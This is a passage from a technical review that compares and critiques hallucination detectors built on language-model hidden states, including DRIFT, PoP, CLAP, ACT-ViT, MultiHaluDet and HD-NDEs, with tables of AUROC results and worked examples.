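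Averaging over tokens also has a drawback. When Zhang and colleagues applied the trained probe to individual tokens, it tended to rate common words such as "The" as correct whatever the answer. In one example, the model answered "18.5 hectares" when the right answer was 100 hectares. The probe gave the digit "8" a 0.99 chance of being correct and "hectares" only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because of the low score on "hectares". That score may reflect the whole answer so far, but the probe did not find the error in the number.

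Unlike most detectors that use hidden states, ICR Probe also needs the attention scores. A 500-token text in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads has about 256 million of them, counting every pair of tokens in both directions. Many fast implementations of attention don't output these scores, so using the detector would mean running a slower version of the model or recomputing them. However, the detector needs only one answer rather than repeated samples, and its performance dropped slightly less than SAPLMA's on datasets not used for training.

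### Distances between layers

Comparing a token's hidden states at different layers without using attention takes less computation. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, observe that a model often departs from the facts in some small part of a response and then moves further towards misinformation. Their detector, HalluShift, compares the hidden states at layer l with those r layers later, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance. It adds features computed from the token probabilities and passes all the features to a trained two-layer network. The labels come from BLEURT, a learned measure of how closely an answer matches a reference.

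The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another. It complements cosine similarity, at least when each hidden state is treated as an unordered collection of numbers. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8 but a Wasserstein distance of 0, because they contain the same numbers. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, but their Wasserstein distance is 1.5.

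It is not obvious whether the hidden states of hallucinated answers should move more or less between layers. The name HalluShift suggests more, but *D2HScore* (2025) treats weak movement as a sign of a possible hallucination and strong, coherent movement as a sign of consistent reasoning. It uses attention weights to pick out important tokens and follows their hidden states through the layers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B in *PARALLAX*, one of which is the cosine distance between the hidden states at 60% and 85% of the model's depth. On HaluBench, a collection of questions from several domains with freely written answers, this distance had an AUROC of 0.31. A value this far below 0.5 means that the hidden states usually changed less for hallucinated answers, as *D2HScore* assumes. On the five other datasets its AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.52, so it carried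 little signal in either direction. A trained classifier can learn the direction from the labels, but if the direction changes between datasets, what it learns on one may be wrong for another.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu call this baseline HalluShift and list it among the methods that fail. The name is misleading because the baseline uses one cosine distance, while Dasgupta and colleagues' detector uses a trained network, probability features and two kinds of distance. The baseline's failure is therefore weak evidence about the original detector. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's reference list also gives the HalluShift paper a different subtitle and different co-authors.

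### Two detectors called DRIFT

*PARALLAX*, from May 2026, also introduces a detector called DRIFT. This detector is unrelated to the DRIFT from January 2026, which reads one layer.

The May DRIFT keeps the full direction of the change between layers, whereas a cosine distance keeps only its size. It reads only four layers, at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the model's depth, which are layers 48, 56, 64 and 68 in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu average each layer's hidden states over the tokens of the answer. For each of the six pairs of layers, they keep the difference between the two averages (8,192 numbers), their cosine similarity, and the length of the difference. The resulting 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 features go into a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

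Subtracting gives such a classifier nothing new to work with. A linear probe with weights w scores a difference as

w · (x(56) − x(48)) = w · x(56) − w · x(48)

so a probe that reads the two hidden states separately could produce the same score. The six differences also overlap, since the step from layer 48 to layer 64 is the sum of the steps from 48 to 56 and from 56 to 64. Three of the differences determine the rest. Only the 12 cosines and lengths go beyond what a linear probe could compute from the hidden states. Subtraction can still help by changing which solutions the penalty favours, and that could matter with 49,164 features and, on HaluBench, 400 training answers.

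Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this with DRIFT-concat, which concatenates the hidden states from the layers at 60%, 70% and 80% of the model's depth without subtracting them. They also ran their own version of SAPLMA, a logistic regression on the last token at one layer chosen by cross-validation. The table gives the average AUROC over 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common false beliefs.

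| Detector | Input | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | six differences between four layers | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT-concat | hidden states of three layers | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA | hidden state of one layer, last token | 0.706 | 0.879 |

DRIFT, DRIFT-concat and SAPLMA are practically tied on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scored below DRIFT-concat on all 12 models and below SAPLMA on 11. Subtracting the layers did not help and probably hurt performance, which is consistent with the algebra. SAPLMA also took 111 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 1.2 seconds for DRIFT, and used about a seventh of the memory.

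Using several layers looks more helpful in a separate ablation on Llama-3.3-70B. All four layers together gave an AUROC of 0.915 on HaluBench and 0.729 on TruthfulQA, while the best single layer gave 0.898 and 0.718. But SAPLMA, which reads one layer, reached 0.911 and 0.751 on the same model. One difference is that SAPLMA reads the last token, while the ablation averages over all tokens. On these datasets, the choice of tokens seems to matter at least as much as the number of layers.

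Hussain and Kantarcioglu report inconsistent scores for DRIFT. When trained and tested on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, it scores 0.915 in the main results but 0.804 in the table on transfer between datasets. On MedHallu, a medical dataset, it scores 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check. They do not explain these gaps, so small differences between their detectors deserve little weight.

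The January *DRIFT*, short for "Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness" (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reads the hidden states of a single intermediate layer and does not compare layers. It passes these states, taken from either the question alone or the question and answer, to a network with 3 to 37 million parameters. When it uses only the question, it can estimate the risk of a wrong answer before the model writes one, so a system could send risky questions to a stronger model.

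Using labels from GPT-4o, Bhatnagar and colleagues report that their detector had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 0.940 when it read the answer and 0.873 when it read only the question. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.785. The detector's figures use the best layer for each combination, so they are somewhat optimistic. On one question dataset, the best layer varied widely between models: about layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of 32 for Llama-2-7B and layer 28 of 35 for Gemma-3-4B. The baselines include neither SAPLMA nor a detector that reads several layers. The January DRIFT shows that a detector can work well using one layer, but not whether more layers would improve it.

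### PoP

The most elaborate use of layer differences is PoP, short for Prediction of Prediction, from August 2026. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, combines the cosine distances between layers with the hidden states themselves. For each token that the model generates, the detector

- rescales the hidden state at every layer, so that layers with larger values do not dominate;
- computes the cosine distance between each pair of neighbouring layers, which gives 31 numbers for a 32-layer model;
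- runs a small attention network over the layers, with each layer's hidden state playing the part of a token, and adds the final hidden state to the averaged result;
- subtracts the previous token's combined vector from the current one, to track changes along the answer.

A small network scores each token from the combined vector, the distances and the change since the previous token. The detector averages these scores over the answer and uses held-out data to rescale the average into a probability of hallucination.

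The equations are not fully consistent. The attention network outputs vectors of 64 numbers, which are added to a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so a step that converts one size to the other must be missing. Badu also defines a weighted average of the cosine distances and calls it the central statistic, but the input to the last network, as printed, does not include it.

On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B, PoP reached an AUROC of 0.755. The ablations compare it with reduced versions:

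| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full PoP | 0.755 |
| Layer-transition features only | 0.701 |
| Static features only | 0.672 |
| Best single layer (layer 24) | 0.668 |
| Network of matched size on the final layer | 0.664 |
| Full PoP with the layers shuffled | 0.583 |

PoP beats the best single layer by 8.7 points, while ICR Probe beats SAPLMA by about 2.5 points on average. The comparison with the matched network suggests that PoP's extra parameters do not fully explain its lead. If the transition features are the 31 cosine distances, those distances alone beat the best layer's 4,096 values by 3 points.

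However, Badu tested on only about 123 questions, 15% of the 817. At that size, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Comparing detectors on the same questions reduces the noise somewhat, but even the lead over a single layer is uncertain, and PoP's lead of about 1 point over semantic entropy could easily be due to chance. The detector has up to 1.4 million parameters but was trained on only about 570 questions.

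The result with shuffled layers may also be weaker evidence than Badu suggests that the order of the layers carries information. Shuffling pushed the score 9 points below that of the static features alone. A detector retrained on shuffled layers could have learned to ignore the scrambled distances and should have done about as well as the static features. The drop suggests that the shuffling was applied to a detector already trained on ordered layers, or that it used a new order each time. Either would damage the input badly and would not isolate the value of the order.

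*PARALLAX* provides an independent check on a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, though it uses ready-made rather than generated answers. Its version of SAPLMA scored 0.656 on TruthfulQA, very near PoP's single-layer results. DRIFT scored 0.628 and DRIFT-concat 0.664, both well below PoP's 0.755. PoP's gain could come from its non-linear network, from reading every layer, or from chance in the choice of test set. Badu names ICR Probe as the closest existing method but did not run it on the same data. He also says PoP loses less than 3.5 points when it moves to other models and datasets, although his own table includes a loss of 4.3.

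## Letting a network learn from the raw states of all layers: CLAP, ACT-ViT and MultiHaluDet

CLAP and ACT-ViT train a neural network on the hidden states of all layers. The idea is that the network can learn which layers matter for each answer, so nobody needs to design a feature. ICR Probe and TriLens instead assume how a hallucination shows up across the layers and keep only a few numbers per layer that fit the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the signal is lost before training starts.

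The usual tool for this is attention, the same operation that language models use to combine tokens. The network computes a relevance score s(l) for each layer and a vector v(l) to pass on. It then mixes the vectors in proportion to the scores:

output = Σ α(l) v(l), with α(l) = exp(s(l)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Suppose that signs of hallucination appear at layer 14 for trivia questions and at layer 28 for reasoning questions. Considering only these two layers, the network might score them 2 and 0 for a trivia question, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and do the reverse for a reasoning question. A linear classifier on both layers can't do this because it uses the same weights for every answer. The drawback is that the network has to learn how to score layers from the same few thousand labelled answers that a simple probe uses.

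### CLAP

CLAP, short for Cross-Layer Attention Probing, is the detector of Suresh and colleagues. It reads a single token, the marker that ends the answer, at every layer. For Llama-7B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this gives 32 vectors. CLAP then

1. multiplies each vector by the same learned matrix, which shortens it from 4,096 numbers to 128;
2. adds a 33rd vector of 128 learned numbers, the classification token, which serves to collect information from the others;
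3. passes all 33 vectors through one or two transformer encoder layers, where attention lets each vector draw on the rest;
4. feeds the final state of the classification token to a linear classifier.

The CLAP paper mentions no positional encoding, the usual way to mark the order of a transformer's inputs. Without one, the network could recognise a layer only by its contents. Anyone rebuilding the network should check whether the released code includes one.

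The paper also gives CLAP's size as 15,000 parameters for a language model with 2 billion. This cannot be right, because Gemma-2B has a width of 2,048, so the matrix in the first step alone has 2,048 × 128 = 262,144 weights. The appendix of the published version lists 930,000 parameters for CLAP on Gemma-2B, which is plausible. On Llama-7B, CLAP has 862,000 parameters with one encoder layer and 1.1 million with two, about the same as SAPLMA's network. A linear probe on one layer has about 4,000.

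Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP with five language models on the datasets TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). They counted refusals such as "I don't know" as hallucinations. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they labelled an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3, a rule that agreed with human labels 96% of the time.

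The table gives the AUROC averaged over the datasets. The detectors were trained and tested on greedy answers, in which the language model picks the most probable token at each step. The attention-head probe is a linear classifier on the output of a single attention head that Suresh and colleagues chose using held-out data. Predictive entropy uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Linear probe, last layer | Small network, last layer | Attention-head probe | Predictive entropy | CLAP |
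|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.781 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.812 | 0.786 | 0.866 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.681 |

CLAP beat the better of the two last-layer probes on every model, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. It lost to the attention-head probe on Gemma-2B and to predictive entropy on Llama-3.1-8B. The loss to predictive entropy means little because it comes entirely from StrategyQA, where every detector was close to guessing on that model. On TriviaQA, CLAP was 3 points ahead of predictive entropy.

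CLAP's gains over the last-layer probes are uneven. On TriviaQA, it led by 2.4 points on both Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it tied on Llama-7B and did slightly worse on Alpaca and Vicuna, which are fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Its other large gain, also 2.4 points, was on StrategyQA with Alpaca. That test set has only 458 questions, so an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of about 2 points.

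The last layer is also a weak baseline, as Azaria and Mitchell's results on Llama-2-7b showed. CLAP's lead of less than 2 points over a last-layer probe is therefore poor evidence that it would beat a probe on a well-chosen layer.

### Training on several answers to the same question

A language model can also sample its answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability. Suresh and colleagues sampled 10 extra answers per question (8 for StrategyQA), which enlarged the TriviaQA training set from 5,000 answers to 55,000. Many questions then have both right and wrong answers, so a detector cannot do well in training just by recognising hard questions.

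The extra training data mattered much more than the choice of detector. On sampled test answers from Llama-7B, it raised CLAP's average AUROC from 0.743 to 0.899 and the linear probe's from 0.758 to 0.888. With the extra data, CLAP scored 0 to 2 points higher than the better last-layer probe across the five models. On every model, this lead was smaller than CLAP's gain from the extra data.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that CLAP can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. But their AUROC appears to pool the answers to all questions, so it could partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions. An AUROC that compares only answers to the same question would test the claim directly.

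How the training data was batched also had a large effect. Putting all the answers to a question in the same batch, instead of spreading them at random, raised CLAP from 0.813 to 0.899 and the linear probe from 0.775 to 0.888 on sampled answers from Llama-7B. A linear probe's training loss has no false minima, so a probe trained for long enough should reach nearly the same solution either way. The 11-point gap suggests that training stopped well short of that solution in at least one of the two cases. Suresh and colleagues chose the learning rate from five widely spaced values, which may partly explain this. Differences of a point or two between detectors could easily come from how well each one happened to train.

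Suresh and colleagues also tried CLAP in a system that replaces suspect answers. When CLAP flags a greedy answer, the language model writes another with DoLa, a method that contrasts the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. Across three models and two datasets, 42.1% of the greedy answers were correct. Using DoLa only on flagged answers raised this to 53.8%. Using it on every question gave 49.1%, which is lower because DoLa spoiled some answers that had been right. But the system worked nearly as well when the last-layer probes did the flagging. On Llama-7B it reached 61.1% with CLAP and 60.2% with a linear probe.

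### Does CLAP need attention?

In an ablation, Suresh and colleagues replaced the attention step with simpler ways of combining all 32 layers. One keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the layers. Another trains a linear classifier on the concatenated layers, with or without first projecting each layer to 128 numbers. The table shows AUROC on Llama-7B, with the last-layer probe from the main experiment for comparison.

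| Detector | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.820 | 0.859 |
| Largest value across layers | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| All layers joined, no projection | 0.831 | 0.871 |
| All layers projected to 128, then joined | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Joining the layers without attention gave the best score on both datasets. It beat the last-layer probe by about 1 point, which is roughly the standard error with 1,800 test questions. CLAP tied with that probe on TriviaQA. Reading every layer may therefore help slightly on this model, but attention does not add to the gain and may reduce it.

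The two joined versions are the same kind of classifier. Like the subtraction in the May DRIFT, the projection gives a linear classifier nothing new, because a weighted sum of the projected numbers is also a weighted sum of the original ones. The projection to 128 dimensions also doesn't rule out any linear classifier, because a linear classifier on 32 layers needs only 32 weight vectors. The small difference between the two rows must therefore come from training. The paper lists 16.9 million parameters for the unprojected version, but a linear classifier on 32 × 4,096 inputs needs only about 131,000. The paper also lists 140,000 operations per answer for this version, which fits the smaller number.

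Plain logistic regression on all the layers was the best detector for answers like those in the training set. Suresh and colleagues defend CLAP's attention step mainly by its results on other datasets. They also compared CLAP with a probe that combines the last 20 tokens at one layer, chosen on held-out data. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2B, this probe reached 0.777 and CLAP 0.763. In that test, reading several tokens at one layer worked at least as well as reading one token at every layer.

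### ACT-ViT

ACT-ViT, which Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, reads activations across tokens as well as layers. It builds on Orgad and colleagues' finding that the signal is often strongest at the exact words of the answer, such as "Canberra" in "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra". The position of these words varies between responses, and finding it may take extra queries to a language model. A detector that reads the whole activation tensor doesn't need to find it.

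Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the tensor as an image, with layers running down and tokens running across, so each pixel is the hidden state of one token at one layer. Each pixel has thousands of channels, compared with three in a colour photograph. The order of the numbers within a hidden state makes no difference, unlike in Factoscope's activation map. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, a blog post about ACT-ViT and related detectors, ffabffrasca argues that a network can learn well from a language model's internal data only if its design suits the structure of that data.

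ACT-ViT first shrinks the image to a fixed size by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value of each channel within a group of neighbouring pixels. The main version pools only across layers and keeps every token, while a second version, for long answers, pools across both. Pooling loses information. For example, if two neighbouring layers hold (1, −3) and (0, 2), the result is (1, 2), and the large negative value disappears. In CLAP's ablation, an extreme form of pooling that took the maximum over all 32 layers scored 4 to 6 points below joining them. ACT-ViT keeps several rows of layers after pooling, so it probably loses less.

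A matrix called the linear adapter then converts each pixel from the language model's width to a common width, D′. All layers and tokens share this matrix, on the assumption that the residual stream keeps the layers in one space. The last part is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into rectangular patches and processes them as a sequence. For example, if pooling left 8 rows and 100 columns, patches of 2 by 10 would make a sequence of 40. Each patch also gets a learned code for its position. Attention among the patches then lets the network weight layers and tokens differently for different answers.

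### One detector for several language models

Most probes work only on the language model they were trained on. Another model may have a different width, and even at the same width its coordinates mean different things. Suppose two models are identical except that one stores its first two coordinates in swapped order. They give the same answers, but a probe trained on one would confuse those two coordinates in the other. A 2 × 2 matrix that swaps them back solves the problem. ACT-ViT's adapters do this on a larger scale, with one matrix for each language model and a single vision transformer shared by all of them.

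The hidden states of real language models differ by more than the order of their coordinates, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that models converge on similar representations, which a linear map can roughly align. To add a new language model, they train only its adapter and leave the transformer unchanged.

The ACT-ViT paper reports that ACT-ViT consistently outperformed probes that read a single layer and token across 15 combinations of language model and dataset, whether it was trained on one language model or several. Training on several improved its results substantially, and training on all 15 combinations took less than three hours on one GPU. The paper also reports strong results on datasets not used in training.

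These comparisons do not isolate the value of reading every layer, because ACT-ViT also reads more tokens than a probe at one position and uses a larger network. The benefit of training on several language models is also separate from that of reading every layer, since a probe on one layer could also use adapters and learn from the same additional labels.

Sharma and colleagues tested ACT-ViT independently, though as a competitor to their own detector, LOTUS. Their table separates results by how they split the data. A question-level split keeps all answers to a question in the same set, while an answer-level split can put them in both the training and the test set. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, with ACT-ViT limited to 20 tokens or to its released default of 100. TyDiQA-GP is a reading-comprehension dataset.

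| Dataset | Tokens | Pooled AUROC, question-level split | Pooled AUROC, answer-level split | Within-question AUROC, question-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.785 |
| TruthfulQA | 100 | 0.857 | 0.882 | 0.793 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 20 | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| TyDiQA-GP | 100 | 0.841 | 0.899 | 0.853 |

ACT-ViT can clearly separate right from wrong answers to the same question, with within-question scores of about 0.79 to 0.85. On TruthfulQA these are 6 to 7 points below the pooled scores, which suggests that question difficulty accounts for part of the pooled scores. Using 100 tokens instead of 20 added at most 3.4 points and took about five times the storage. LOTUS scored higher than ACT-ViT on the question-level split at both settings, although it uses only nine layers. This comparison is suggestive at most, because developers usually tune their own detector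 more carefully than a rival's.

### MultiHaluDet

MultiHaluDet, from May 2026, reports much higher scores than CLAP or ACT-ViT. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, describe it as a detector that follows hidden states through the full depth of a language model. It belongs with CLAP and ACT-ViT because a transformer learns to weigh the layers, but its input is not the raw hidden states. The detector has four stages:

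1. It passes the question and a finished answer through the language model and computes summary statistics at each layer.
2. A neural network with attention combines the layers into one vector.
3. Five copies of this network, each trained on a different four-fifths of the data, produce vectors for the answers that they did not train on.
4. Six standard classifiers, including random forests and a support vector machine, make predictions from these vectors, and a logistic regression combines the predictions.

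The first stage samples 32 layers, which covers every layer of the two models in the study, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. On an 80-layer model, it would skip more than half the layers. At each layer, the statistics describe the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over all tokens. They include the length, mean, standard deviation, extreme values, share of values near zero, and kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. The detector also uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

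Like HalluShift's Wasserstein distance, these statistics ignore the order of the numbers in a hidden state. Linear probes rely entirely on the hidden state's direction, so MultiHaluDet discards the information that most other detectors use and keeps mainly the size and spread of the values.

Alvi and colleagues tested it on HaluEval and TriviaQA. The table compares the AUROC of the full system with that of versions missing one component and of SAPLMA on the last layer. The multi-scale module lets the network compare single layers as well as groups of neighbouring layers.

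| Detector | Mistral-7B, HaluEval | Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B, HaluEval | Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.894 | 0.841 | 0.870 | 0.800 |
| MultiHaluDet | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Final layer only | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| Without the multi-scale module | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| Without the five-copy stage | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.882 |

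MultiHaluDet beats SAPLMA by 9 to 18 points, or 13 on average. The layers before the last account for only about 5 of those 13 points, since MultiHaluDet still beats SAPLMA by 8 on average when it reads only the last layer. The five-copy stage adds about 10 points. Without it, MultiHaluDet scores slightly below SAPLMA on HaluEval with Mistral-7B, even though it reads every layer. SAPLMA is also at a disadvantage because it reads only the last layer.

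The large effect of the five-copy stage is odd, because two copies of a network can learn the same pattern but store it in different places. For example, a hallucinated answer might become (1, 0) in one copy and (0, 1) in the other. Alvi and colleagues average the five copies' vectors for each test answer, which in this case would give (0.5, 0.5), unlike anything the final classifiers were trained on. Averaging the copies' predictions would avoid the problem. They do not discuss this or explain why the method works so well despite it.

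The TriviaQA labels may explain some of the high scores. Alvi and colleagues took the correct answers from the dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, so a detector could do well by recognising the source of an answer without detecting whether it is true. The size and spread of hidden states might be enough for that. Scores of 0.98 on this dataset are therefore hard to compare with those of CLAP, where each language model wrote its own right and wrong answers.

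Alvi and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate both datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the two models and two datasets.

| Language | Best baseline | MultiHaluDet |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.837–0.954 | 0.982–0.985 |
| French | 0.805–0.921 | 0.949–0.962 |
| Bangla | 0.678–0.784 | 0.863–0.891 |
| Amharic | 0.526–0.623 | 0.734–0.785 |

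Performance is lower in languages that are rarer in the two language models' training data, which Alvi and colleagues attribute to weaker factual recall in those languages. MultiHaluDet leads in every language, by the widest margin in Bangla and Amharic. It is unclear whether the detector was trained on English and then applied to the other languages, or trained on each of them. Only the first approach would show that signs of hallucination carry over between languages. Alvi and colleagues checked 100 translations per language in each dataset and found that 96% were accurate.

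### Input size, parameters and storage

The table compares the detectors for a language model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The storage figures assume two bytes per number, and the ACT-ViT figures cover hidden states before any pooling across layers.

| Detector | Numbers per answer | Storage per answer | Storage for 5,000 training answers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer and token | 4,096 | 8 KB | 41 MB | about 4,000 |
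| CLAP | 131,072 | 0.26 MB | 1.3 GB | about 1 million |
| ACT-ViT, 20 tokens | 2.6 million | 5.2 MB | 26 GB | one adapter per language model and a shared transformer |
| ACT-ViT, 100 tokens | 13.1 million | 26 MB | 131 GB | the same |
| MultiHaluDet | a few hundred statistics | about 1 KB | a few MB | probably over 17 million |

Alvi and colleagues do not give a parameter count for MultiHaluDet, so the estimate is a lower bound. Each copy of the network has six transformer layers of width 384. In a standard design, the attention matrices alone then have 6 × 4 × 384² ≈ 3.5 million weights, or 17.7 million for the five copies. MultiHaluDet has the smallest input of the three detectors but probably far more parameters than CLAP.

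When Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with the 20-token probe, they cut the training set from 5,000 answers to 2,000 because the hidden states of all layers and tokens took up so much GPU memory.

A detector needs less storage in use than in training. CLAP needs only the last token, so a system can overwrite the hidden states of earlier tokens as the answer grows. Suresh and colleagues report that CLAP uses 29 to 40 million operations per answer on Llama-7B, compared with about 14 billion for the language model to generate one token. ACT-ViT needs every token, but its main version pools the layers and applies the adapter to each token separately, so a system could compress each token's hidden states as soon as the model produces them and keep only the compressed version.

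Bar-Shalom and colleagues report a detection time of about 10 microseconds per answer. This probably leaves out the pooling of long answers, because just reading the 0.2 gigabytes of their 512-token example from GPU memory, at 2 terabytes per second, would take about 100 microseconds. MultiHaluDet, as Alvi and colleagues describe it, runs the language model once more over the finished question and answer, which takes more computation than any of the detectors.

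## Neural differential equations: following the answer token by token

*HD-NDEs*, which Li, Geng and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, follows the answer's tokens at a single layer, usually the last, and treats each token as a moment in time. CLAP, ACT-ViT and MultiHaluDet instead read every layer of the language model. The paper describes HD-NDEs as "capturing the full dynamics of LLMs within their latent space", which can suggest that it reads every layer too.

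### Layers as time and tokens as time

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes, and solving it means working out the quantity's value at later times. Euler's method, the simplest way to do this on a computer, repeatedly adds the current rate, multiplied by a step size, to the current value. The residual stream grows in a very similar way, since its update

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(x(l))

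has the form of an Euler step of size 1, with the layer number as time. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) relies on this reading to train a transformer's layers in parallel.

Li and colleagues cite earlier work on this analogy as a reason to expect differential equations to suit language models. But the analogy does not carry over to their own equations, which run from token to token. Each token's hidden state starts from that token's own embedding and picks up information from earlier tokens through attention, rather than being the previous token's state plus an update. Neighbouring tokens such as "the" and "sun" can have very different hidden states, and nothing guarantees a smooth path between them.

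*Hallucination Basins* (2026) describes the path of one token through the layers and the path of final hidden states through the answer as equivalent views, but they contain different data. For a 20-token answer from a 32-layer model, one token's path through the layers has 33 points, counting the starting vector, and the path through the answer has 20. Only the path through the layers can show updates that cancel out, as in the earlier toy model.

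### An error in the middle of the sentence

The reason to follow an answer token by token is that a last-token probe such as SAPLMA can miss early errors. In "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", SAPLMA relies on the language model to carry the effect of "doesn't" forward to "sun". A detector that reads every token can also use the hidden state at "doesn't".

Li and colleagues support this argument with a one-dimensional plot in which the final tokens are nearly identical. The plot is weak evidence because two states that nearly match in one dimension can still differ in thousands of others, and a probe can use any of them.

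### The pipeline

For each statement, HD-NDEs

1. takes the last layer's hidden state for every token (4,096 numbers for Llama-2-7B and 5,120 for Llama-2-13B);
2. shortens each hidden state to 1,024 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which gives a sequence y(0), y(1), …, y(n);
3. computes a starting vector z(0) from this sequence with a small network, h, and lets a differential equation carry z along the answer;
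4. condenses the resulting vectors z(0), …, z(n) into one vector with a function k, and passes it to a linear classifier with a sigmoid, which outputs the probability that the statement is a hallucination.

PCA keeps only the coordinates along the directions in which the data vary most. The directions that best separate true from false statements may not be among them, so PCA can discard useful signal. In an ablation on Vicuna-13B, all three versions of the detector did better as they kept more components, and 1,024 worked best. Li and colleagues do not specify the function k or the length of z, so anyone rebuilding the detector has to choose both.

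### Three kinds of equation

In a neural differential equation, a neural network computes the rate of change. HD-NDEs has three versions, which differ in how they feed the answer into the equation.

The first uses a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE):

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds

Here f is the network. The equation determines all later values of z from z(0), so the tokens can influence z only through this starting vector, a limitation Li and colleagues mention. Their definition of h is also inconsistent, because the formula gives h the whole sequence while its stated input is a single vector. If h read only the first token, the detector would get the same input for "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", since the language model's first hidden state cannot depend on later words. The neural ODE does better than chance on such pairs, so h presumably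 reads more than the first token.

A neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE) takes in the tokens as it goes:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) dY(s)

Y is a smooth curve through the points y(0), …, y(n), and f now outputs a matrix that converts a change in Y into a change in z, so z stays constant wherever Y does.

The advantage is that z can depend on the whole path, not only its endpoint. Suppose y and z are single numbers, z starts at 0, and dz = w dY, with w = 1 on the first step and w = 2 on the second. If one answer follows the path 0, 1, 1 and another follows 0, −0.5, 1, both paths end at 1, but z ends at 1 for the first answer and 2.5 for the second.

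| Path | First step | Second step | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| 0, −0.5, 1 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 2.5 |

Both paths end at 1, so a probe on the last token would give both answers the same score, while z separates them, but only because w changes. If w were 1 throughout, the steps would add up to the end point minus the starting point, and z would be 1 for both paths.

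The final z in this example equals 2y(2) − y(1) − y(0), which a linear classifier on all three tokens could compute directly. Unlike that classifier, the differential equation works for answers of any length, and f can depend on z, so the effect of a token can depend on the tokens before it.

The last version uses a neural stochastic differential equation (neural SDE), which adds random noise:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds + ∫₀ᵗ g(s, z(s)) dW(s)

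W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and the network g sets the size of the noise. As printed, this equation gets no more information about the answer than the neural ODE does. Noise can still help in training by making it harder for the detector to overfit a small dataset. But the same answer could also get a different score each time, unless the detector averages several runs.

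### Solving the equations and training the networks

A computer solves these equations in small steps. For the neural ODE, Li and colleagues use the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method (RK4), which evaluates f four times per step and averages the results:

z(t+1) = z(t) + (Z₁ + 2Z₂ + 2Z₃ + Z₄)/6

Z₁ is the rate at the start of the step, Z₂ and Z₃ are successive estimates of the rate halfway through, and Z₄ estimates the rate at the end. For example, if dz/dt = z and z starts at 1, the exact value after one step of length 1 is 2.718. Euler's method gives 2, and RK4 gives 2.708. The neural CDE can use the same solver because multiplying f by the slope of the curve Y gives an ordinary equation, dz/dt = f(t, z) dY/dt. The neural SDE uses the Euler-Maruyama method, which adds f and a random number scaled by g at each step.

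Accuracy of this kind matters when an equation describes a physical process. Here no true curve exists between one token and the next, so a more accurate solver does not bring z closer to anything in the language model. With a step of 1 per token, Euler's method would turn the neural CDE into

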